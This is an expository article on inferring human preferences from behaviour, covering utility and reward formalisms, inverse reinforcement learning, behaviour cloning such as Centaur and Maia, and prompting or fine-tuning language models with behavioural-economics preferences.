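# Inferring what people want, and building artificial agents that choose as people do

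## Wants, mistakes and choices

Preference inference means trying to work out what a person wants from what they do or say. Economists use it to forecast how households will respond to a new tax, and psychologists study how people do it in everyday life. In artificial intelligence (AI), some researchers use it to build agents that behave as people do, such as simulated pedestrians in a traffic model. Others use it to build agents that act on people's behalf, such as household robots or the software that picks stories for a news feed.

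Inferring what people want and building agents that choose as people do both start from a record of human choices. People choose badly in predictable ways. They forget, give in to temptation, hold false beliefs, and often plan only a step or two ahead. The record therefore reflects both their wants and their mistakes, without showing which is which. An agent that copies the choices will copy the mistakes too, so an agent meant to serve the person has to distinguish what the person wants from what they chose by mistake.

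### A walk to lunch

Suppose a woman passes a doughnut shop on her way to lunch every working day. She buys a doughnut on 70% of days and a salad on the other 30%, but every morning she says she intends to have the salad. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) studies a similar case, in which a simulated walker sets off for a vegetarian café, comes near a doughnut shop and eats there instead.

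Several explanations fit the woman's lunches. She may like doughnuts better, with an occasional salad for variety, and her morning talk of salad may be habit or a way of sounding sensible. She may want the salad until she is standing outside the shop, where she usually gives in to temptation. She may misjudge the doughnut, expecting it to keep her full until evening and never connecting it with her hunger at three o'clock. Or she may think a salad means a long detour because she doesn't know about the salad bar near her office. The facts above don't rule out any of these explanations, and more than one could be true at once.

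### Preferences, utilities and rewards

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), a preference is a subjective comparative evaluation: some particular person ranks one thing above another. "She prefers the salad to the doughnut" becomes, in symbols, salad ≻ doughnut. Theorists usually add two conditions. Preferences are complete if the person can compare any two options, and transitive if ranking X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, goes with ranking X at least as high as Z. Real people violate both, but when the conditions hold one can usually summarise the whole ranking in a utility function *u*, which gives each option a number such that

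X ≻ Y if and only if *u*(X) > *u*(Y).

These numbers show only the order of the woman's preferences. Scores of 2 for the salad and 1 for the doughnut mean the same as 200 and 1. To give meaning to the gaps between scores, theorists look at choices between gambles, a method that Frank Ramsey pioneered in the 1920s and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern refined in 1944. If she is indifferent between getting a doughnut for sure and a coin toss between a salad and no lunch, the doughnut's utility lies halfway between those of the salad and no lunch. Utility in this sense summarizes preferences and need not measure pleasure.

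AI researchers more often score single steps, because their agents act over time. The standard framework is the Markov decision process, which Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out as the common ground of economics and machine learning on this subject. It has a set of states *s* (where the person is, what is on offer), a set of actions *a*, probabilities for the next state after each action, and a reward function *R*(*s*, *a*), which scores each action in each state. A discount factor β, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A policy π(*a* | *s*) gives the probability of each action in each state. For the woman at the shop,

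π(doughnut | passing the shop) = 0.7 and π(salad | passing the shop) = 0.3.

The value of a policy is the total discounted reward that it brings on average:

*V* = E[*R*₀ + β*R*₁ + β²*R*₂ + …],

where *R*₀ is the reward now, *R*₁ the reward one step later, and so on.

A made-up example shows why the timing of rewards matters. Suppose a doughnut gives her a reward of 3 at the counter and −2 in the afternoon, a salad gives 1 both times, and β is 0.9. The doughnut is worth 3 − 1.8 = 1.2 and the salad 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, so the doughnut is more rewarding at first but worth less overall. Evans and colleagues gave the restaurants in their model both an immediate and a delayed utility so that the model could represent options that tempt people at short range.

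### From wants to behaviour

A reward function describes what someone wants. It does not settle what she will do, because that also depends on how well she pursues it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call the missing piece the planner. A planner *p* is a function that takes in a reward function and returns a policy:

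policy = planner(reward), or π = *p*(*R*).

All of a person's rationality, irrationality and bias goes into *p*. With the numbers above, the same reward function leads to different lunches under different planners. A far-sighted planner, which adds up the whole stream of rewards, buys the salad every day. A greedy planner, which takes the action with the largest immediate reward, buys the doughnut every day. A planner that is greedy on seven days in ten and far-sighted on the other three produces the woman's actual lunches.

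The explanations of her behaviour then become different ways of filling in *p* and *R*:

| Explanation | Reward function | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Taste | Doughnut scores higher overall, with some reward for variety | Sound |
| Temptation | Salad scores higher overall | Gives too much weight to whatever is close at hand |
| Misjudgement | Salad scores higher overall | Wrong forecast of how she will feel later |
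| Ignorance | Salad scores higher, unless it costs a long walk | Sound reasoning from an incomplete picture of the neighbourhood |

Ignorance does not quite fit this formalism. A woman who has never heard of the salad bar makes no error of reasoning, yet her lunches still fail to match her wants, and the formalism can only represent her missing knowledge as part of the planner. In this literature, "mistake" often covers both bad reasoning and good reasoning from bad information.

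An observer sees only π, and has to assume something about *p* to infer *R*. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call that assumption a behavioural model. They doubt that anyone will ever have an exact one, since a complete account of how wants lead to actions would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that many different pairs of planner and reward function yield the same policy, so the observer cannot infer the model from the data without further assumptions.

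### Three senses of "what she prefers"

The woman's purchases suggest different preferences from the ones she states in the morning. Revealed preferences are what a person's choices imply, stated preferences are what the person says, and informed preferences are what the person would want with full information and clear thinking.

Under the simplest definition of revealed preference in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one option is at least as good as another for a person if she chooses it from some set that contains both. The woman has chosen doughnuts when she could have had salad, and salad when she could have had doughnuts, so by this definition she is indifferent between them. The definition doesn't take the 70 to 30 split into account. To conclude that she leans towards doughnuts, we must first assume that people more often choose what they prefer, which is already a modest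 behavioural model.

Her morning remark can also be read in two ways. It may be a report from the one person with direct access to her mind, or it may be one more piece of behaviour to explain, like what she does at lunch.

Informed preferences are hypothetical, so nobody observes them. The philosopher Richard Arneson described his own as those he would have after thorough deliberation "with full pertinent information, in a calm mood, while thinking clearly" and without errors of reasoning. Such preferences are hard to work out from the ones a person has now. In the lunch case, her informed preferences depend on which explanation is right. More information should change little if taste explains her lunches, but a single fact might change her order if she misjudges the doughnut or does not know about the salad bar.

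The gap matters to economists in practice because they commonly use people's choices to judge what is good for those people. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *How are Preferences Revealed?*, call a person's actual interests "normative preferences" and list five conditions under which choices are a poorer guide to them: passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience, marketing by third parties, and decisions whose good and bad effects come at different times. Weighing a doughnut now against hunger at three o'clock is a decision of the last kind, and a shop window is a form of marketing. They recommend combining several kinds of evidence, including reported and informed preferences, without treating any one kind as decisive.

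### Imitating and helping

How much this matters depends on what the agent is for. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir distinguished inferring a reward function for its own sake from inferring it to learn a policy from an expert. Skalse and Abate explain that the inferred preferences must match the person's real intentions as closely as possible when the aim is to understand what the person wants, but need not match them when the aim is imitation, as long as they help the imitator.

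A program that simulates the woman for a café owner planning how much to bake should buy a doughnut on 70% of days and announce each morning that today will be a salad day. It must reproduce both her wants and her mistakes, but it doesn't need to tell them apart. A reward function that favours doughnuts, combined with a sound planner, will serve the café owner as well as one that favours salads, combined with a planner that becomes less reliable outside the shop. The program can even work without a reward function. Rawat and Rust explain that imitation learning needs only enough pairs of states and actions, and doesn't assume that the person acts rationally. A method can also perform well after inferring the wrong reward function. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng showed that a learner can perform almost as well as an expert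 without recovering the expert's reward function.

Now imagine an assistant that orders her lunch. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave this aim a formal statement: a robot and a human are both rewarded according to the human's reward function, and the robot does not know at the start what that function is. An assistant that merely copied her would order doughnuts on 70% of days. The cost of doing so is its regret, the value lost by following one policy instead of the best one:

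regret = *V*(best policy) − *V*(policy followed).

If she is tempted, and the numbers given earlier are right, each doughnut loses 1.9 − 1.2 = 0.7, and copying her loses 0.49 per lunch on average. If her tastes are reversed, so that the doughnut is worth 1.9 and the salad 1.2, the salads are the errors and copying her loses 0.21. If she values variety for its own sake, the mixture may be what she wants, and copying her loses nothing. The assistant's data are the same in every case. Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A model could predict that person's smoking very well and still fail to identify what the person values.

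But an imitator can ignore the true explanation of people's choices only while circumstances stay the same. If the doughnut shop moves two streets away, a woman who loves doughnuts will go and find it, while a woman who was tempted by the smell will probably eat more salad. Both explanations fit the choices made on the old route, but they predict different choices on the new one. Economists meet the same problem with policies that a country has never tried. Rawat and Rust note that Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars and has varied it so little that past data could not show what a cut would do. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) instead estimated car buyers' preferences and simulated other tax rates. They found that a lower tax on new cars with a higher tax on fuel would leave most Danes better off, raise revenue and reduce emissions. "Better off" is judged here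 by the preferences that people's car purchases imply, so any mistakes people make when they buy cars affect the result.

### Origins of the problem

Most nineteenth-century economists explained choice as the pursuit of pleasure and treated utility as an amount of pleasure. In the early 1900s Vilfredo Pareto argued that nobody could measure such an amount and that social scientists should use rankings instead. Paul Samuelson went further in his 1938 paper *A Note on the Pure Theory of Consumer's Behaviour*. He argued that once economists had stopped treating utility as a psychological fact, using it to explain behaviour was circular. He proposed to "start anew" and define preference through choice, with no reference to mental states.

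On that definition, the lunch puzzle cannot arise, because the woman prefers whatever she buys and no purchase can be a mistake. Most economists have not gone as far as Samuelson, but they kept his method for deriving rankings from choices and testing whether the choices are consistent. Da Silva and Bonini (2026) point out in *Revealed Preference and Order Representation* that a finite set of choices may fit a coherent ranking without determining which ranking it is.

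Computer scientists came to the question through engineering. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, and somebody has to specify the reward. This is easy for chess (1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw) but not for driving well or clearing a table. Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, posed the inverse problem of finding the reward function that an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour in a variety of circumstances, measurements of what it senses and a model of its surroundings. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, formulated the problem in terms of Markov decision processes and gave three algorithms for it. They also found that a large set of reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal, an ambiguity that has remained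 a problem for the field. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal.

Econometricians had been working on a similar problem since the 1970s and 1980s, largely independently, and Rawat and Rust show that the two fields have converged on much the same mathematics. Both fields started by assuming that the people or machines they study are optimising something. The woman outside the doughnut shop may not be optimising anything, and researchers have responded to that possibility in different ways.

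### The main positions

In behaviour cloning, designers train a model to predict a person's action in each situation without modelling what the person wants. Other designers write human-like preferences into an agent directly, using what psychologists and economists have measured about how people choose. Standard inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from behaviour on the assumption that people choose almost rationally. Evans and colleagues, among others, also infer a reward function, but they include people's biases and false beliefs in the model of behaviour. In another approach, developed by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues and their successors, the machine starts without knowing the person's reward function, learns about it from the person and remains uncertain about it. Some psychologists and philosophers doubt that people always have existing preferences to infer,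 since people often construct their preferences when asked about them.

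## Copying choices without inferring preferences

The café owner's simulated customer can work without a reward function, and there is a good case for leaving it out. To infer one, the designer has to assume how the customer plans, and a wrong assumption may lead to wrong predictions as well as wrong preferences. Copying the customer's choices directly avoids that risk and can also capture habits that nobody has a theory of.

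Some researchers also defend copying on safety grounds. A program designed to be indistinguishable from a person should do what a person would do, and few people would try to cause a catastrophe. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) explain why they reject six arguments that a sufficiently advanced imitator would threaten humanity with extinction.

### How behaviour cloning works

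Behaviour cloning treats imitation as an ordinary prediction problem. In *An Invitation to Imitation*, Bagnell (2015) traces it to Dean Pomerleau's work on autonomous driving in the late 1980s. Pomerleau drove a vehicle and recorded coarse camera images, each paired with a steering angle. He then trained a small neural network to predict the angle from the image. Finally, he let the network steer by applying the angle it predicted from each new image.

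The same steps work for any choice. The designer collects pairs of situations *s* and actions *a*, picks a family of models, and adjusts the model until its predictions fit the pairs. When people choose from a list of options, the usual measure of fit is the log loss, −ln π(*a* | *s*), which is small when the model gave a high probability to the action the person took. If the model gives the woman's doughnut a probability *q*, its average loss over many lunches is

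−0.7 ln *q* − 0.3 ln(1 − *q*).

This loss is lowest at *q* = 0.7, where it equals about 0.61. A model that treats the two lunches as equally likely has a loss of 0.69, and one that is certain she will choose the doughnut has an infinite loss the first time she chooses the salad. Training therefore pushes the model towards the frequencies of her actual choices, including her mistakes.

### How errors build up

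Bagnell describes a program that researchers trained to copy a human driver's steering in a racing video game. It predicted the steering well, even on images it had not seen in training. But it still failed three or four times a lap, and no amount of extra data fixed this.

When an agent copies people, its actions affect what it sees next. If it is driving a car, a small steering error takes it away from the centre of the road, and the images it then sees are unlike most of its training data. This makes another error more likely. Good drivers rarely go near the edge, so their data contain few examples of how to get back.

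Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Suppose the copy errs with probability *e* per step in the situations that the expert meets, and each step costs at most 1. Over *T* steps,

cost of the copy ≤ cost of the expert + *e* × *T*².

*T* is squared because a longer task gives the copy more chances to make a first mistake and leaves more steps that can go wrong afterwards. With *e* = 0.01 and *T* = 100, the bound is 100, which would mean failing at every step. If one mistake never led to another, the copy would make only one mistake on average. Actual losses can be much lower than the bound. In a made-up task where the first mistake ruins every later step, a copy with a 1% chance of making that mistake at each step would spend about 37 of the 100 steps in failure.

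Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that extra cost does grow with the square of *T* in some tasks, and propose a remedy called DAgger (dataset aggregation). The copy drives while the teacher indicates the right steering angle at each moment. These corrections are added to the training data, the copy retrains on the enlarged set, and the cycle repeats. In the racing game, this brought failures close to zero per lap with the same number of examples from the teacher. DAgger infers no preferences either, but it needs a teacher on hand to correct the copy, which is hard to arrange when the data are a record of purchases made years ago.

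Later theory is more favourable to plain behaviour cloning. In 2024 Dylan Foster and colleagues showed that a copy trained with the log loss may do no worse as tasks get longer. The log loss of a whole sequence of actions is the sum of the losses at its steps, so a model that fits each step well has also learned how likely whole sequences are. Part of the improvement arises because Foster and colleagues hold the total possible reward fixed as tasks get longer, whereas Ross and Bagnell let the possible penalty grow with every step.

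*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) shows that this result depends on the chosen family of models. If none of them can represent the expert's policy, performance worsens with length again. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, show that continuous actions, such as steering angles, can be much harder to copy than discrete ones. They construct tasks in which a smooth, deterministic copy makes errors that grow exponentially with the number of steps, even though small disturbances would die out if the system were left alone. Predicting several actions at once can avoid this, as can demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of situations (*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, 2025). In most psychology experiments,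 people press one of a few buttons, so the milder results for discrete actions are more relevant there.

### Centaur

The best-known attempt to copy human choices across many tasks is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues introduced in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, 2025). They started with Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. They gathered data from 160 psychology experiments, in which about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices, and rewrote each person's session as text. The collection, called Psych-101, includes gambling, memory, learning and planning tasks.

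The team trained Llama further on these sessions, a process called fine-tuning, and counted its errors only on the words that recorded a person's response. They kept the original parameters fixed and trained a set of additional ones, equal in number to 0.15% of the total. This is behaviour cloning on a large scale. The situation is the text of the instructions and everything that has happened so far, the action is the person's next response, and there is no reward function.

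Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the other 10%. They compared it with unmodified Llama and with 14 cognitive and statistical models, most of them built for particular kinds of task. One of the 14 was a version of prospect theory, a standard account of how people choose between gambles. Centaur predicted people's behaviour better than these specialised models in all but one experiment.

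They then tried experiments that were not in the training data. The first changed the story around a familiar task. Psych-101 includes a two-step game in which players choose spaceships to search planets for treasure, and the new version used magic carpets. The second added a third option to a gambling task that had only two in the training data. The third tested logical reasoning, a domain the team had deliberately left out. The scores below are average log losses, so lower is better.

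| Test | Centaur | Unmodified Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| New cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Third option added | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none available |

A loss of 0.44 means giving people's actual responses a probability of about 64%, against 57% for the specialised models, a moderate advantage. The gap in the third row is large partly because Binz and colleagues fitted the specialised model on the two-option task. With three options, it did little better than guessing, which would score 1.10.

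A copy that predicts one response at a time never has to continue from its own errors, so the team also had Centaur play whole sessions, feeding its responses back into it. In a two-armed gambling task, it scored 54.1 points on average and people scored 52.8. In the spaceship game, some people repeat whichever choice was just rewarded, some plan using what they know about where each ship goes, and others mix the two. Centaur's simulated sessions showed the same spread of strategies. These checks covered three of the 160 experiments, but they suggest that errors did not compound there as they did in the racing game.

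### Behaviour without cognition

In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) argue that Centaur is on the way to a unified model of behaviour "*sans* cognition". In their view, a theory of the mind has to propose mechanisms that rule out some behaviour. For example, no serious theory allows people to remember long lists of words better than short ones, but Centaur would have learned that pattern just as readily if it had been in the training data. Orr and colleagues also object that the human participants never saw the text versions of the experiments, so Centaur and the people it copies were not doing quite the same tasks.

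Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026, *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*) call it an "ascription fallacy" to infer from matching behaviour that a machine works as a mind does. They gave other language models written information about the structure of the two-step game, without training them on it. Some fit almost as well as Centaur, with no statistically significant difference.

Binz and colleagues had already softened their position before these papers appeared. According to Orr and colleagues, a 2024 preprint presented Centaur as the first true unified model of human cognition, a claim that the *Nature* paper tempers. The published paper describes turning the model into a unified theory as the next step and shows how that might begin. In one experiment, people chose between two products using four expert ratings of each. Another language model suggested a strategy that participants might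 be following. The team turned this strategy into a simple formula, then revised it using choices that Centaur predicted correctly and the formula did not. The revised formula fitted people's choices about as well as Centaur did, and a psychologist could understand it. This answers part of the complaint, because it shows that a model can help people find the mechanisms behind choices even if it only copies those choices.

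A different objection would be more damaging to someone who only wants a good copy. People in experiments often repeat themselves, so a model might score well by continuing the pattern of earlier responses while ignoring the task. Xie and Zhu (2025) and Liu and Ding (2025) reported that Centaur kept much of its accuracy in a few experiments when they removed most of the task information. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, tested the idea on more experiments, using smaller models they trained on the same data. Across 27 experiments, the models lost about 16% of what they had learned when the instructions were removed. They predicted worse than chance when the details of what participants saw and the feedback they received were replaced with phrases such as "a shape" or "some points". Choice history alone therefore cannot explain the results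 in most experiments, although it may explain much of the accuracy in some.

Lehmen, Wyrich and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition*, found something similar outside psychology. In nine studies of programmers reading code, Centaur matched the programmers' responses more closely than Llama did and depended less on their earlier answers.

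### Smaller successors

Oh and Gobet trained fourteen models, ranging from 135 million to 14 billion parameters, and found that size hardly mattered on familiar experiments. Models with 3 to 8 billion parameters matched their reproduction of the original when given about the same small amount of added trainable capacity. A model with 0.6 billion parameters also matched it when given more.

The eight models compared most closely scored between 0.51 and 0.54 on familiar experiments, but between 0.79 and 1.03 on 18 experiments outside the training data, where the larger models did clearly better. On these new experiments, only three of the fourteen models beat an ordinary language model that had not been trained on human choices. A small copy is enough for a café owner whose menu never changes, but for new menus, training a small model on past choices may be worse than using a good general model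 as it is.

Another successor, *Cross-Centaur* (2026), adapts a model with 8 billion parameters to follow the same individual across different tasks, a step towards the digital twins that a later section covers.

### Chess at a human level

Chess allows a direct comparison between copying people and starting from what they want, because the goal is known and excellent planners exist. To give amateurs a fair opponent, programmers traditionally weakened a strong engine such as Stockfish, for example by limiting how far ahead it searched. A weakened engine has the right reward function, winning, but it doesn't make its mistakes where people do.

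In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020) trained nine versions of a network called Maia to imitate human chess players. Each version learned from 12 million online games by players in one narrow band of skill. Maia predicts the human move in a position without searching ahead. At its best, it matched just over half of people's moves, compared with about four in ten for weakened versions of the chess engine Stockfish. Each Maia was most accurate for players near the level it had trained on, whereas the weakened engines tended to match strong players better than weak ones, even when set to play badly. In 2024, Tang, Jiao and colleagues introduced Maia-2, a single network that covers the whole range of skill.

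Strong players are harder to copy this way because they calculate moves ahead. In *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) trained a model called Allie on human games, including how long players thought and when they resigned. They then let it search further ahead in positions where a person would think longer, using its estimate of who was winning. Against opponents rated from 1000 to 2600, Allie's playing strength was within 49 rating points of theirs on average, much closer than the same model without search. Most of what made Allie's play humanlike came from imitation, but matching people's strength also required a goal and some planning.

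### Where copying falls short

If temptation explains the choices of the woman at the doughnut shop, an agent that copied them perfectly would leave her 0.49 worse off per lunch. More data would only make a copy reproduce her mistakes more accurately.

Critics also say that a copy cannot outperform the people it imitates, which is roughly right, but there are exceptions. If many players each blunder in their own way, a program that always picks the most common move will avoid most of the blunders. *Transcendence* (2024), by Edwin Zhang and colleagues, describes a chess model that sometimes outplayed everyone whose games it had learned from, for this reason. This fails when people share a mistake or one person keeps repeating it. A program that always picked the woman's most common lunch would order the doughnut every day. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, suggests in his essay *Against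 mimicry* that a program could also do better by copying a person who has help from an AI system.

A copy also has no standard for choosing in conditions that its data do not cover. It can only extend past patterns, whereas a reward function can rank outcomes that nobody has met before. Centaur extended those patterns well to a task about magic carpets, but the smallest successors extended them poorly to new experiments, and the method gives no way to tell in advance which will happen. Even an accurate prediction of people's choices might be a bad guide, since people make mistakes in new conditions too.

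Christiano's main objection in *Against mimicry* is that copying can go wrong even when the person mostly gets things right. He grants the appeal of an agent that "never does anything you wouldn't do", but points out that machines and people have different abilities, so a machine often cannot copy a person exactly. Suppose a person teaching a robot to stack blocks succeeds 95% of the time, in about three seconds, and knocks the pile over the other 5%. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over just as the person does.

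By many natural measures, the robot imitates the person best by failing every time, because the person fails on 5% of trials and never stacks slowly. Log loss also favors failing over slow stacking, since putting probability on slow stacking does nothing to reduce the loss. Yet the person obviously wants the robot to stack slowly. This argument does not directly contradict Cohen and Hutter, who consider imitators advanced enough to copy people closely. It applies to imperfect imitators, and Christiano expects most realistic systems to be imperfect in any rich domain.

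He thinks maximisation is the sensible response, though he hopes someone can repair direct imitation. The robot could pursue the outcomes the person seems to want, as in inverse reinforcement learning, or choose the actions a human rater scores as closest to the intended behaviour. Either way, the designer needs some account of what the person was trying to do.

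## Writing human-like preferences into an agent

Behavioural economists have spent decades measuring how people's choices depart from careful self-interest. Many think a short formula can describe each kind of departure, with one or two numbers estimated from experiments. A designer who agrees can write the formula into an agent, fill in the published numbers and have the agent pick the highest-scoring option, without needing to copy anyone's choices.

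### Gains and losses

In prospect theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some reference point, usually what they already have. The value of an outcome *x* is

*v*(*x*) = *x*^*a* for a gain, and *v*(*x*) = −λ(−*x*)^*a* for a loss.

An exponent *a* below 1 makes each extra dollar count for less than the one before. The loss weight λ sets how much more a loss counts than a gain of the same size. In *Advances in Prospect Theory*, Tversky and Kahneman (1992) had 25 graduate students choose between gambles and sure amounts. The median estimates were 0.88 for *a* and 2.25 for λ. The full theory also adjusts probabilities, because people overweight small ones and underweight moderate and large ones.

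Suppose someone offers an agent with these numbers an even chance of winning 150 or losing 100. Without the adjustment to probabilities, the bet scores

½ × 150^0.88 − ½ × 2.25 × 100^0.88 ≈ 41 − 65 = −24.

Declining scores 0, so the agent declines, even though the bet would bring in 25 on average. It would accept the bet only if the possible gain were about 251 or more. When Tversky and Kahneman asked the students what gain would make up for an even chance of losing 100, the median answer was 202, so the formula makes the agent somewhat too cautious on this bet.

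### Fairness and morality

Other formulas describe how people treat each other. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, proposed that some people dislike unequal outcomes, especially when they are the ones with less. For two players,

utility = own payoff − α × (amount by which the other is ahead) − β × (amount by which the other is behind),

where an amount counts as zero if the gap runs the other way. The weight α is often called envy and β guilt (this β is not the discount factor). Fehr and Schmidt assume that α is at least as large as β, and that β lies between 0 and 1.

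The main test case is the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other either accepts or rejects the offer, leaving both with nothing. If the proposer offers $20 out of $100, a selfish player accepts. A player with α = 1 scores the offer at 20 − 60 = −40 and rejects it, as they would any offer below a third of the money. Real players often reject low offers too.

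Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, mix self-interest with a moral question: what would happen if everyone acted as I do? Their formula is

utility = (1 − κ) × (payoff given what others are likely to do) + κ × (payoff if others did the same as me).

A player with κ = 0 is purely selfish, and one with κ = 1 considers only the moral question. In a prisoner's dilemma, for example, two players might get 65 each if both cooperate and 25 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 90 and leaves the other with 10. If a player thinks there is a 30% chance that the other will cooperate, cooperating brings 26.5 on average and defecting brings 44.5. If both players did the same thing, cooperating would bring 65 and defecting 25. Defecting therefore scores higher when κ = 0.1 (about 43 against 30), but cooperating scores higher when κ = 0.5 (about 46 against 35).

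Alger and Weibull also argue that evolution favours this mixture when people cannot see each other's preferences. *Homo Moralis and Regular Altruists* gives a counterexample to that result and a way to repair it. A designer can use the formula whether or not evolution favours the mixture, as long as it describes the choices the agent should make.

### Preferences given by prompt

The easiest way to give a language model a preference is to describe it in words. Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, call the result *Homo silicus*, after *Homo economicus*, the rational agent of economic theory. Their first draft used GPT-3, and a February 2026 revision repeats the experiments with newer models.

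In one set of experiments, models played "dictator games" that Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin had run with people in 2002. One player chooses between two ways of dividing money, and the other has no say. In one game, 52% of people chose 400 each over a less equal division with a larger total. Without further instructions, the models' choices were quite unlike people's, although the original paper was almost certainly in their training data. Llama 3 70B tended to choose selfishly, while GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek mostly chose the larger total.

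Instructions such as "You only care about your own payoff" changed this. With few exceptions, each model then chose as the instruction required. Horton and colleagues looked for the mixture of selfish, fair-minded and total-maximising agents that best matched people's choices. For GPT-4o, the best mixture was 53% selfish, 10% fair-minded and 37% total-maximising.

They then tried the mixtures on two-stage games, in which the first player can either settle the division or leave it to the second. The mean squared error, averaged over the four models, was 0.094, compared with 0.182 without instructions. This means the typical error in predicting the share of people who would choose an option fell from about 43 percentage points to 31. That is a real improvement, but 31 points is still a large error.

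### Preferences given by training

In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025) found that prompts worked less well in games where a player has to anticipate someone else. They used the ultimatum game, a trust game (one player can invest money, and the other can share the proceeds or keep them) and a prisoner's dilemma in which the second player sees what the first has done. They compared the results with those of 112 people in an earlier study.

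In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4o cooperated 98% of the time after the first player had cooperated, compared with 31% for people. People's rate ranged from 15% to 50% depending on the payoffs, whereas GPT-4o's never fell below 90%. When told to be selfish, or to weigh self-interest against morality, it still cooperated often, largely regardless of the payoffs. A model playing dictator games only has to compare the payoffs, which may be why prompts were enough for Horton and colleagues.

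Lu and colleagues therefore fine-tuned GPT-4o. They wrote 400 examples for a selfish agent and 400 for a *homo moralis* with κ = 0.5. Each example set out a prisoner's dilemma with new payoffs, the calculation that the agent's formula called for and the choice that scored highest. Afterwards they estimated envy, guilt and morality from each agent's choices in all three games:

| | Envy (α) | Guilt (β) | Morality (κ) |
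|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4o before training | 0.04 | 0.61 | 0.05 |
| Selfish agent: target | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Selfish agent: result | −0.03 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Moral agent: target | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Moral agent: result | −0.01 | 0.44 | 0.41 |

Training moved most of the estimates in the intended direction, but the moral agent kept much of GPT-4o's guilt, and the selfish agent became slightly more moral. The selfish agent always cooperated when it moved first in the prisoner's dilemma, even though in one version its own stated expectations implied an average payoff of 27.5 for cooperating and about 50 for defecting. Lu and colleagues suspect their training examples contained too many games in which cooperating first was the right answer. They treat the estimates as summaries of behaviour rather than the model's true preferences.

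The agents also behaved differently outside these games. In a simulated market with two sellers, competition would lead to a price of 1.47 and a monopolist would charge 1.93. When the prompt stressed long-run profit, pairs of untrained models charged an average of 1.84, selfish agents 1.73 and moral agents 1.64. Each average comes from three runs.

The selfish agent's answers in a test with self-driving cars are harder to reconcile with the formulas. The agent rated its willingness to buy a car that sacrifices its passengers to save more lives at 87.5 out of 100 with a coworker on board, but at 20 with a family member. Lu and colleagues attribute this to self-interest. But a selfish passenger should want the car that protects its passengers, and the agent rated that car at 0 with a family member on board.

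Lu and colleagues aimed at two stylised characters rather than the human values in the table, so their results don't show that a formula can make a model play as people do. A designer also can't assume that other models start where GPT-4o did. Two OpenAI reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, almost never cooperated in the same games, except by accepting offers in the ultimatum game. Lu and colleagues also cite a 2026 study in which Thomas Cook and others estimated language models' inequality aversion and patience from the models' choices. These preferences changed with the framing of a question and became less stable in complicated tasks that unfold over time.

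### Ten thousand gambles

Formulas like these are only useful for imitation if they predict what people do. Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) ran the largest test for choices between gambles in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*. They collected people's choices online for 9,831 pairs of gambles, more than thirty times as many as any earlier collection.

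Theorists usually propose a particular curve for the value of money. Peterson and colleagues instead had neural networks find the best curve that each theory allows, then checked how often each theory predicted which gamble most people preferred. Expected utility theory, which gives each payoff a personal value but takes probabilities as they are, was right for 81.4% of pairs of gambles. Prospect theory, which also adjusts the probabilities, was right for 82.3%. A network that could combine all the information about both gambles in any way was right for 84.8%.

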